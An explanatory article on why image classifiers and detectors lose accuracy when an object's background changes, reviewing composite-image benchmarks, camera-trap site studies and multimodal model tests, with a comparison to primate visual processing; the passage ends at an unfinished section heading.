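# How image classifiers fail when the background changes, and how animal vision compares

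## What does it mean for an image classifier to depend on the background?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and outputs a label for the object in it. Many classifiers score highly on standard collections of photographs but fail on ordinary objects in unusual places. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed how ClarifAI.com, a commercial service, tagged photographs of cows. The service gives each tag a confidence between 0 and 1. For a pasture scene, the top tags included "Cow", "Pasture" and "Grass", each at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. A second beach photograph got "Mammal" at 0.96, but "Cow" was again missing from the top five.

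Three photographs cannot prove much. The beach tags are all correct, and "Cow" may have ranked sixth. The animals also differ in size and pose, so the beach may not have caused the failure. Here, a classifier depends on the background if its answer changes when the object stays the same and everything outside it changes. Researchers test for this by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into others. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models this way, some of them recent. Accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower with the least related backgrounds than with the most related ones.

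### How a classifier learns to name a picture

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A classifier is a long formula that turns those numbers into one score for each label on a fixed list, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

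Training adjusts the weights using photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, a program computes a penalty, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and adjusts the weight slightly to lower it. It goes through the whole collection of photographs many times. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

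In ordinary training, the label "cow" applies to the whole photograph, and nobody marks which pixels show the cow and which show the field. The training loss falls just as much when the evidence for "cow" comes from the field as when it comes from the animal. Training can therefore strengthen weights that respond to grass as well as weights that respond to horns.

Classifiers differ in how they combine information from different parts of a picture. A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights (5 by 5, for instance), across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a blade-like texture. The filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, whereas a unit connected separately to each pixel of a 100-by-100 picture would need 10,000.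 The next layer applies filters to the outputs of the first, so its units cover a wider area. With 3-by-3 filters, a unit in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, in the second 5 and in the third 7. Near the end, many networks average each filter's output over the entire picture before computing the label scores. This discards the location of each response, so strong grass responses from all four corners are added into the same sum as the responses from the animal.

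*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which uses self-attention instead of a sliding filter. The network cuts each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and training determines the weighting. An extra list of numbers, the classification token, gathers information from the patches, and the network uses it to predict the label. A patch of sand in the corner can affect a patch of cow in the first layer, while a convolutional network needs several layers to connect them. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional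 networks of similar size, but they caught up after training on 14 million to 300 million pictures.

Vision-language models instead replace the labels with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. One network converts the picture into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for the text. Training takes a batch of *N* pairs and raises the similarity of the *N* true matches while lowering that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes out the candidate labels, and the model picks the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training photographs. Captions are much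 richer than single labels, but they may still not teach a model to tell the cow from the beach, because a caption can mention the beach too, and anything in the picture that helps to find the right caption lowers the training penalty. In the tests by Bersch and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy declined with unrelated backgrounds, as the other models' did.

### What a test score can and cannot show

Accuracy is the share of photographs that a classifier names correctly. Measuring it on the training photographs would be misleading, since a model with millions of weights can partly memorise them. Developers therefore split a collection at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, called the held-out test set. A model that has only memorised its training photographs does badly on this set.

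Randomly dividing a collection of photographs also gives the training and test sets the same regularities. Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show dogs, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the dogs indoors. The rule "grass means cow, indoors means dog" is right 95% of the time in training and about as often on the test set. A rule based on the animals' bodies that is right 95% of the time gets the same score. On cows indoors, the background rule is always wrong and the body rule is still right 95% of the time, but the test set has too few of these pictures for the overall score to reveal the difference.

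*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to classify by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all gave the right answer on the original pictures, so accuracy on those pictures could not show which of the three the network used. A convolutional network could not have learned this position rule, because its filters treat every position alike, but it could still learn to rely on a background feature such as grass.

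A rule like this, which works on the training and test sets but fails once an incidental correlation breaks, is called a *shortcut*. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives an example from NICO, a collection of photographs where cows in the training images typically stand on grass. The trained model recognised a cow on grass but did poorly on a cow at home. This is better evidence than the commercial tagger because here the researchers knew what the model had trained on.

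### Scenery, likelihood and light

"The background changed" can mean at least three things, and the beach photographs probably involve all of them.

The background can change and still be typical for the object. A coyote that walks past one camera in the American Southwest and later past another has different bushes and rocks behind it, but both places are normal for a coyote. Beery and colleagues tested this kind of change in their wildlife-camera experiment, reported in the same paper as the cows.

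An object can also be unlikely in a scene. A classifier may have trained on thousands of beaches but hardly any with cows on them. Unlikeliness depends on the pairing of object and scene, since a gull would not be unusual on the same beach, and it comes in degrees. Bersch and colleagues painted the original object out of photographs and ranked other objects by how far their class was from the original object's class. They computed this distance from the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each label, so it measures how similar two classes are in the classifiers' weights, not how often the two occur together in the world. Accuracy fell on average as the object became less related to the original, but it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related settings than natural ones. The accuracy curves had a different shape when the researchers used distances based on word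 meaning instead.

The background also affects an object's contrast. Luminance is the amount of light coming from a point, and contrast is the difference between that luminance and the luminance around it, divided by the average of the two. Suppose a cow's flank has a luminance of 60 units and the grass behind it has 40. The difference is 20 and the average is 50, so the contrast is 0.4. At dusk, with half the light, the values are 30 and 20, and the contrast is still 0.4. If the same flank, still at 60, is in front of sand at 100, it is darker than its surroundings and the contrast is −0.5.

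Light can change on its own, as it does in front of a fixed camera between noon and evening. If a cow moves to a second pasture under the same sky, the scenery changes, but the light and the likelihood of seeing a cow there stay the same. Likelihood is harder to change on its own, because making the scene unlikely for a given object always requires different scenery. An experimenter can, however, keep the scenery fixed and swap the object, or match the brightness of two backgrounds. In ordinary photographs the changes tend to happen together, because a beach is an unusual place for a cow and is often brighter than a field.

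Composites add another complication, because cutting and pasting leaves traces around the object. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) checked for this by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded from the main comparison any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8.

### Separating the object, and the route through the primate brain

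Segmentation, or figure-ground separation, means working out which parts of a picture belong to the object and which to its surroundings. A classifier does not need to do this, because it outputs only a label and engineers train it without testing whether it can outline the object. They train other networks specifically for segmentation, and these assign a category to every pixel.

In primates, the signals used to recognize objects travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, to a chain of cortical areas: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, put the delay at about 10 milliseconds per cortical area, so activity specific to a picture has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. The retina and the relay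 station help deal with variation in luminance and contrast. V1 neurons respond to simple features, such as the orientation of a line, in a small part of the view. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations over a larger area, and their joint activity indicates which object is present. Signals also travel back down the chain through feedback connections. According to Papale, Williford and colleagues (2025), in *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation*, these connections mostly strengthen or weaken responses that the forward signal has already started, and raise activity for the figure above activity for the background.

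*Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes experiments in which Lamme and Roelfsema recorded from neurons in V1 while monkeys viewed a square patch of slanted lines on a field of lines slanted the other way. The neurons signalled the slant after about 40 milliseconds, the edge of the square about 40 milliseconds later, and the square as distinct from its background after roughly 40 more. Removing the higher visual areas eliminated only the last signal. Whether segmentation always needs feedback from these areas remains disputed. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* cites evidence that animals can still detect such figures after losing much of the feedback to V1, and that some influences of the surroundings arrive too early for feedback to explain. DiCarlo and colleagues treat rapid recognition as a largely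 forward process. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* notes that standard convolutional networks resemble this forward route and lack feedback connections.

### When using context becomes an error

Using the surroundings is often sensible. People do it too, and recognise objects faster where they expect them. The reasoning fits in one line of probability, assuming that an object of a given kind looks much the same wherever it is:

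odds of "cow" given everything = odds of "cow" given the scene × how many times likelier this appearance is for a cow than for something else

Suppose the odds of a cow on a beach are 1 to 1,000. If a distant brown blur is twice as likely to appear when a cow is there as when one isn't, seeing it raises the odds only to 1 to 500, so "not a cow" is still the best guess. A close, clear view might be a million times more likely when a cow is there, which raises the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour. A classifier that weighed context properly would rely on the beach background when it saw the blur, but would still identify the cow in the clear view.

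We can test whether a classifier relies too much on the background by changing only what surrounds an object and keeping the object's pixels fixed. The object must be visible enough to identify on its own. If a correct label becomes wrong, the classifier has given the background too much weight. A drop in confidence alone does not count. The task also matters, since "beach" is a fine answer from a system meant to describe scenes.

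Removing the background does not meet this standard. The models that Bersch and colleagues tested scored about 12 to 16 points lower on black, white or noise backgrounds than on the original photographs. Some of that drop may come from hard cases in which the background had legitimately helped. When shown backgrounds with no object in them, six representative models still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. This shows how much information the surroundings hold, and a model is not wrong to learn it.

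Li's comparison with plain grey is a much closer test of whether classifiers depend on the background. Twenty classifiers had to name cut-out objects, choosing among eight labels, first on grey and then on eight kinds of background. For airplanes, accuracy was 51 points lower on buildings than on grey, so on average at least half of the airplanes went from a right answer to a wrong one. On clouds, accuracy fell by only 4 points. For dogs, it changed by at most about 2 points on any background. Buildings might be harder than clouds because airplanes rarely appear in front of them, or because a cluttered wall of windows hides the outline of any object. Under either explanation, the buildings caused the errors, since the same classifiers could name those airplanes on grey.

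## How much accuracy is lost when the background behind an object is swapped?

Classifiers may have missed the airplanes in front of buildings because of the clutter or because the pairing was unlikely. A large set of composite images can help separate these explanations. An experimenter could start with thousands of cut-out objects and thousands of empty backgrounds. In one test set, every object gets a background from its own class, so a fish gets the water from another fish photograph. In the second set, the experimenter assigns the same backgrounds at random. Both sets contain the same objects and, on average, the same amount of clutter, so a difference in accuracy should come mostly from the pairing.

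Comparing composites with other composites also matters because cutting and pasting damages the image. Cutting out a dog can remove an ear or leave a rim of the old lawn around the animal. Pasted edges are more abrupt than natural ones, and the object may be lit from a different side than its new background. Removing an object causes problems too. A black rectangle in its place still shows its rough size, which is a clue to its class. A generative network can fill the hole more naturally, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) avoided this because such a network may have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

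### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broader classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has 450 photographs per class. A program traced the outline of each object, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs by hand. Each photograph has eight versions. One is the original, and one shows the object alone on black. Three replace the object with a black silhouette, a black rectangle, or a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. The last three put the object on a background from its own class, a random class, or the next class on the list, which is always a wrong one.

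A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet named 96.2% of the originals correctly. It scored 82.3% on composites with own-class backgrounds and 76.3% on those with random ones. The background gap is the difference between the last two figures:

82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points

This slightly understates how much accuracy is lost with a wrong background. If all nine classes are equally likely to be drawn, the background comes from the object's own class one time in nine, so a background from a different class lowers accuracy by closer to 7 points.

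The larger loss, 13.9 points, is between the originals and the own-class composites. Some of it must be damage from cutting and pasting, and some may be a real effect of context, since a fish's own stretch of water fits its size and lighting better than another fish's water does. The accuracies alone don't show how much each contributes. The total loss from the originals to the random-background composites is 19.9 points, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the background.

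The gap varied a lot between networks. It ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 for five others trained only on photographs from the nine classes, including a ResNet-50 at 14.3. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but left the question open, because training with finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and adding more photographs made no noticeable difference. Training on composites with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap, as a later section discusses.

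Networks could label many pictures correctly from the scenery alone. When the object was removed and a strip of the scene covered its place, the networks trained on the nine classes correctly labeled 41.5% to 45.7% of the pictures, against 11.1% for guessing. The ImageNet-trained networks scored only 11.9% to 20.7%. Not all of this accuracy came from the scenery. A network trained only on objects over black still scored about 23% on background-only pictures, presumably from traces of the missing object's size.

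Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a much weaker claim than an error rate of 87.5%, because one such background was enough for an object to count. The most effective insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of objects that were not insects, but few other insect backgrounds were nearly as effective.

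Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on empty scenes, yet backgrounds misled them less often. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on random-background composites rose faster than accuracy on empty scenes, and the gap tended to shrink. A small MobileNet that scored 67.9% on ImageNet had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks, at 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend is loose, though, since EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ImageNet (77.2% and 77.6%) but had gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

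### ImageNet-9 with newer models

Those figures describe convolutional networks from 2020 and earlier. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-9 to test three vision transformers trained on about 92 million captioned pictures. One used CLIP's training method, and another used SigLIP, which scores each pairing of picture and caption separately. The third used the team's own method, LeVLJEPA, which trains the network to predict the caption's embedding from the picture's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs.

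| Model | Training for the test | Own-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | Whole network, on all of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | Whole network, on the nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| CLIP method (2026) | Final layer only, on the nine classes | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 |
| SigLIP (2026) | Final layer only, on the nine classes | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 |
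| LeVLJEPA (2026) | Final layer only, on the nine classes | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues froze each network and trained one new layer on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. That layer could learn any link between the nine classes and their usual scenery. The second row is therefore a fairer comparison than the first, which wrongly suggests that the gap has doubled since 2020. The newer models do slightly better than the second row, but they differ from the ResNet-50 in both design and training data, so it's unclear what produced the improvement.

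Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive of the three to background, because its accuracy fell least between the originals and the random-background composites (17.2 points, against 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for the CLIP method). Those drops include the damage from cutting and pasting. SigLIP is ahead by 0.2 points on the background gap, which largely cancels out that damage, but this lead is too small to rank them. All three still lose about 11 or 12 points by that measure, so training on captions has not removed the problem.

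### Backgrounds ordered by distance

ImageNet-OOC1k, the test set that Bersch and colleagues built to compare 35 models, orders backgrounds on a scale rather than using only own-class and random ones. The main experiment used 260 empty scenes and up to four cut-outs from each of 918 classes. A program scaled each object to roughly half the width or height of the scene and placed it at random, producing about 954,000 composites.

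The scale comes from the last step of a classifier, which compares the numbers describing a picture with one list of weights per label. Two labels with similar lists respond to similar evidence. For classes *i* and *j*, with weight lists *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is

*D* = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (|*u*ᵢ| |*u*ⱼ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the lists, and the distance is one minus that fraction. With two weights per label, for example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 and a distance of 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0 and a distance of 1. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from their ten classifiers on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked the classes by distance from the painted-out object. If that object was a hen, other birds get low ranks.

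Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points across the 35 models. The decline was gradual, with each step of 100 ranks multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 0.963, so the odds fell by roughly a third over the whole scale.

Part of the 14.5-point fall arises because some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and the hard ones may be more common at the far end of the scale. After allowing for differences between individual cut-outs and backgrounds, and for position and size, Bersch and colleagues still found a fall of 9.9 points, which seems a better estimate of the effect of distance itself. Rough edges don't seem to explain the fall, since allowing for jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge left the slope almost unchanged in a separate sample of 30,000 composites.

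This 9.9-point loss can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's 6.0-point loss on ImageNet-9. Confusing one dog breed with another is an error when there are 1,000 labels, but not on ImageNet-9, where both are labeled "dog".

### Is the distance test circular?

Eight of the 35 models tested had contributed weights to the scale, but this overlap doesn't seem to explain the decline, because those eight didn't decline the most. They fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six related models that hadn't contributed and 13.3 for 21 models from other families.

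Bersch and colleagues also ordered the composites by the weights of one contributor at a time. Seven of the eight tested contributors lost about as much accuracy on their own scale as on the others, an average of 11.4 points against 11.1. The eighth, ResNet-101, lost 24.3 points on its own scale and only 10.9 on the others, but the other 34 models also lost an average of 20.5 points on ResNet-101's scale.

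They also checked this with three networks trained on unlabeled pictures (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE), adding a final layer to each and training it on ImageNet's labels. Scales based on the weights of these new layers gave average declines of 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points, so the result doesn't depend on the ten original classifiers.

Whether accuracy declines steadily depends on how "related" is defined. When Bersch and colleagues ordered classes by the similarity of their photographs, measured with DINOv2, accuracy fell and then recovered, ending about 2 points higher than it began. Distances in WordNet, a tree of concepts, also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline appears when "related" means that a trained classifier relies on similar evidence for both classes. Some of that shared evidence could be scenery. If two sea creatures have similar weights partly because both appear in water, a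 background from one would help the classifier recognize the other. This would make the decline less surprising, but it would still affect anyone using the classifiers. Nobody has yet checked whether the classifier-based scale agrees with people's judgments of similarity.

The decline is also an average over scenes. Accuracy rose with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, and rose strongly on 25 of those (a rank correlation above 0.5). Most of the strongest declines came from natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this is because natural scenes look much alike and create firm expectations, while almost anything can turn up in a room or a street. The choice of objects can't explain the difference between scenes, because every background was paired with the same 918 classes.

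In the empty scenes, six models named the missing object in 13.3% of cases, and many other answers were near misses. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Other answers, such as "seashore" or "valley", described what was visible but counted as errors. A generative network had filled the holes in these scenes, a method Xiao and colleagues had wanted to avoid. People inspected every scene, but a classifier might still pick up traces that a person would miss, so 13.3% may be somewhat too high an estimate of how often models can name the object from the scenery alone.

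### Real photographs in unusual settings

For ObjectNet, a test set released in 2019, crowd workers photographed everyday indoor objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, instead of cutting and pasting the objects onto new backgrounds. It holds 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021), which reanalysed the ObjectNet result, reports that leading classifiers scored about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

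A loss of that size can't be attributed to background alone, because the rotations and viewpoints changed too. Borji also pointed to clutter, since an ImageNet photograph often shows a single object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph usually shows several. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 pictures and gave six networks only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on whole pictures run through the same code, and 10 to 15 points higher than the originally published scores. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

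This gain probably overstates the effect of the background. Cropping removes the scenery, but it also enlarges the object and removes other objects that the network could have named. If a banana lies next to a toaster, ObjectNet counts "toaster" as wrong even though there is a toaster in the picture. Even with the boxes, the networks scored well below their ImageNet level, so a large loss must come from rotation, viewpoint and other differences. Borji judged many of the pictures hard for people too. The networks in the reanalysis were all convolutional, from AlexNet to MNASNet, so its figures don't describe current models.

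### The elephant in the living room

Object detectors have a harder job than classifiers because they must find every object in a picture and return a box and a label for each. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector missed the elephant in several positions and labelled it a chair in one. With the elephant present, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and relabelled a chair as a couch. The elephant is part of the background for these other objects, so adding it is another way to change the background while leaving an object in place.

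The average effect was much smaller than the living room example suggests. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. By a fairly loose standard of agreement, the two sets of boxes disagreed at 20.6% of positions. But at many of those positions, the pasted object partly covered another object. Where it covered none, the share was 4.5%.

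In an experiment on a single picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't correct the label. When the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label became "cat", but when they then put random noise outside the box, it became "dog". The detector was therefore using the surroundings as well as the cat to choose its label.

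Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the edges of pasted objects may be unlike anything in the training pictures. Odd combinations of objects can't fully explain the errors, because similar ones appeared when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph. In one of these pictures, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

### Chat models and unlikely objects

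Multimodal chat models, such as GPT-5, take a picture and a written question and answer in text. They usually combine a vision network with a language model, and either part could cause background errors. There is little evidence on how swapping the background affects these models. The tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly change which object the question is about, or remove the object, rather than show the same object against a new background.

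Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show in *ORIC* that GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. In a pilot test, they changed only the object in each of 50 ordinary yes-or-no questions about photographs. "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle, which was also there but less expected. For a rural scene containing a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep. Four models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. F1 reflects both missed objects and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50.

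Visual difficulty could explain the drop, although Li and colleagues rule it out because the photographs were the same. The vehicle may have been smaller or blurrier than the bat, and a cow looks far more like a sheep than like a truck. The pilot therefore can't separate the effect of surprise from that of visibility.

The full ORIC test has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and half of the correct answers are "yes". GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 79.6. Two recent object detectors scored about 72. GPT-5 answered "yes" only 42% of the time, so it missed more objects than it invented. The selection of questions again makes these results hard to interpret. For the "yes" questions, Li and colleagues took the smaller half of the objects in each picture and kept those that GPT-5, given a list of the other objects, had judged unlikely to be there. A sensible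 observer would lean towards "no" for small objects in unlikely places, so an unknown part of the shortfall is reasonable use of context.

Another hint comes from *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models reason across several scenes. Most could recognize the objects in a single picture, but they reported more nonexistent objects when similar ones were present. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on which objects occurred together in training. However, the main test was comparing scenes, which is harder than naming an object.

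*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the highest error rates, for three small open models. Before any correction, their overall accuracy was between 54.4% and 62.7%, and their accuracy on the worst of four combinations of object and context was between 32.0% and 47.5%. In a separate test, the uncorrected baseline wrongly reported an object in 56% to 65% of pictures that showed its usual surroundings without it. The 56% is for pictures chosen because they had typical surroundings and no object. The higher figures are for pictures in which the researchers had masked or painted out the object, which can leave traces of its shape.

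Even that 56% is uncertain. The same study reports an F1 score of 79.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, a standard test of whether an object is present, while Li and colleagues measured 98.0 for the same model on a sample of POPE questions. Their sample had only 50 questions, all chosen to fit the scene, so it may have been easier. But the prompts or scoring in the later study may also have lowered the models' scores, in which case its rate of false reports may be too high.

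## What happens when a classifier is used in a place it was not trained on?

Researchers can use camera traps to study backgrounds without editing the images. Biologists leave these cameras, which take pictures when they sense heat or movement, at one spot for months. The scenery at each spot stays almost the same while animals come and go, and another camera in the same region photographs the same species against different scenery. Because the cameras trigger automatically, no photographer has centred the animal or waited for good light.

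A fixed view also gives a network an easy shortcut, because each site has its own mix of species. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied 546 cameras and found that the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's images on average. The most common species alone must therefore average at least 35%. A network that recognised only the site, and always answered with that site's most common species, would be right more than a third of the time on average, but this shortcut would not work at a new site.

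### Twenty sites in the American Southwest

Beery and colleagues tested classifiers at new sites using 57,868 images from 20 cameras. They kept to one region so that the plants and animals would be similar across sites. The 15 image classes include single species, such as coyote, and broader groups, such as bird.

The researchers picked nine sites at random and used them only for testing. They used a tenth site to decide when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on images from even-numbered days and tested on images from odd-numbered days, which gave training and testing the same mix of seasons. When they instead split the images at a single date, the test became harder even at the same sites, because the vegetation and the animals had changed.

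Their classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one version on whole images and another on images cropped to the boxes that paid workers had drawn around the animals.

| What the network saw | Error at seen sites | Error at unseen sites | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.15 |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.40 |

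On whole images, the network's error rate more than doubled at sites that were not in its training data. This comparison leaves out empty frames, but including them made little difference (20.83% error at training sites and 41.08% at new ones). Beery and colleagues also estimated that a class needed about 10,000 training images to match, at new sites, the error rate that 500 images gave at training sites. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points.

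### What cropping removes, and what it leaves

Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it more than halved the error at both familiar and new sites. The gap in error between the two fell from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but the ratio did not fall, and the error at new sites was still more than double the error at familiar ones.

Cropping removes scenery, but it also enlarges the animal, as it enlarged the objects in Borji's test. If larger animals halved the error at both kinds of site, the gap in points would halve too, even if the background had no effect. The table therefore does not show that scenery causes about half of the loss. The ratio of the errors is more informative here, and it suggests that the scenery outside the box is not the whole cause. Some scenery also remains inside the box, because a rectangle around a coyote includes the grass between its legs.

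Many things besides the background change from site to site. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, lists infrared lighting, camera placement, animal posture and the regional mix of species alongside vegetation. In the American images, some cameras used infrared light at night and others used a white flash. Two of the mistakes that Beery and colleagues show, on cropped images from unseen sites, have little obvious connection with the background. The network labelled one bobcat "cat" and another, in an unfamiliar pose, "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84.

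Beery and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. The overall mix of species was similar in the seen and unseen test sets, so a shortage of familiar species probably doesn't explain it. A shortage of pictures from each training site didn't explain it either, since accuracy on crops at unseen sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to the ten available also changed little, although the researchers expected that far more than ten would help. They did not equalise camera type, angle or lighting across sites, so the experiment measures the overall effect of moving to a new place, of which the background is one part.

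### Larger losses, and why the figures disagree

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, using 47,279 images that Parks Canada had collected from 36 sites in Alberta and labelled. The best of their six convolutional networks, DenseNet201, classified 95.6% of images correctly at sites it had trained on and 68.7% at sites it hadn't. The accuracy of the other five also fell by more than 25 percentage points.

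The 95.6% figure is probably inflated. The cameras took bursts of five pictures, one second apart, and the researchers assigned single images to training or testing at random, so many test images had a nearly identical image in the training set. For the unseen sites, they divided the sites into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. This avoids the near-duplicates, but some species, such as the Canada goose, appeared at only a few sites. If all of those sites were in the test group, the network could not have learned to name the bird. The fall of 26.9 points therefore reflects memorised pictures and missing species as well as new scenery. Beery and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping each burst together and choosing a single region.

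Researchers still commonly test classifiers on images from the sites they were trained on. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report that 98.8% of their British detector's boxes were correct on images from the same pool of sites and cameras as its training data. They leave testing at new sites to later work. An earlier British model from the same project was much less accurate than expected on another team's pictures, according to Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*.

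Training on many more sites may reduce the loss. Fergus and colleagues cite a model for Gabon that scored 90% on images from 227 camera stations not used in its training. Schneider and colleagues cite a North American model, trained on 3.7 million images, that scored 81.8% at an unseen site. They attribute its smaller loss to the larger number of backgrounds in its training images. That is plausible, but the test covered only four hoofed species at a single site, which is much easier than sorting images into 55 classes.

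At the other extreme, *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) trained CLIP, with a small added network, on camera-trap images from the Serengeti and tested it on the American images of Beery and colleagues. Accuracy was 84.77% on the African images and 16.17% on the American ones. Background can't account for all of that drop, because the animals also changed, from species such as zebras and wildebeest to species such as opossums.

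### Finding the animal before naming it

Beery and colleagues also trained object detectors and scored them by mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding every animal and penalises false boxes. One detector scored 77.1 at seen sites and 70.2 at unseen ones. Its error was therefore 30% higher at unseen sites, compared with 115% higher for classifying whole images. When the researchers used only the detector's most confident box from each burst, it scored almost the same at seen sites (84.8) and unseen ones (84.1). The ability to find an animal seems to carry over to a new place much better than the ability to name it.

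Most current systems therefore work in two steps. MegaDetector, a network trained on millions of images from many projects, first draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle and labels it. Software then cuts out each animal, usually with a margin around it, and passes the crop to a classifier that names the species. The aim is for one detector to work almost anywhere, so that a local team only has to supply the classifier. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* describes the reasoning behind cropping, which is that backgrounds differ between sites and most models evaluate the whole image. The 2018 crop results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, but cropping clearly reduces errors.

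Running a detector before the classifier introduces other errors. An animal the detector misses never reaches the classifier, and if the detector draws a box around a bush, a classifier with no label for "nothing here" will label the bush as an animal.

### A British test of two current systems

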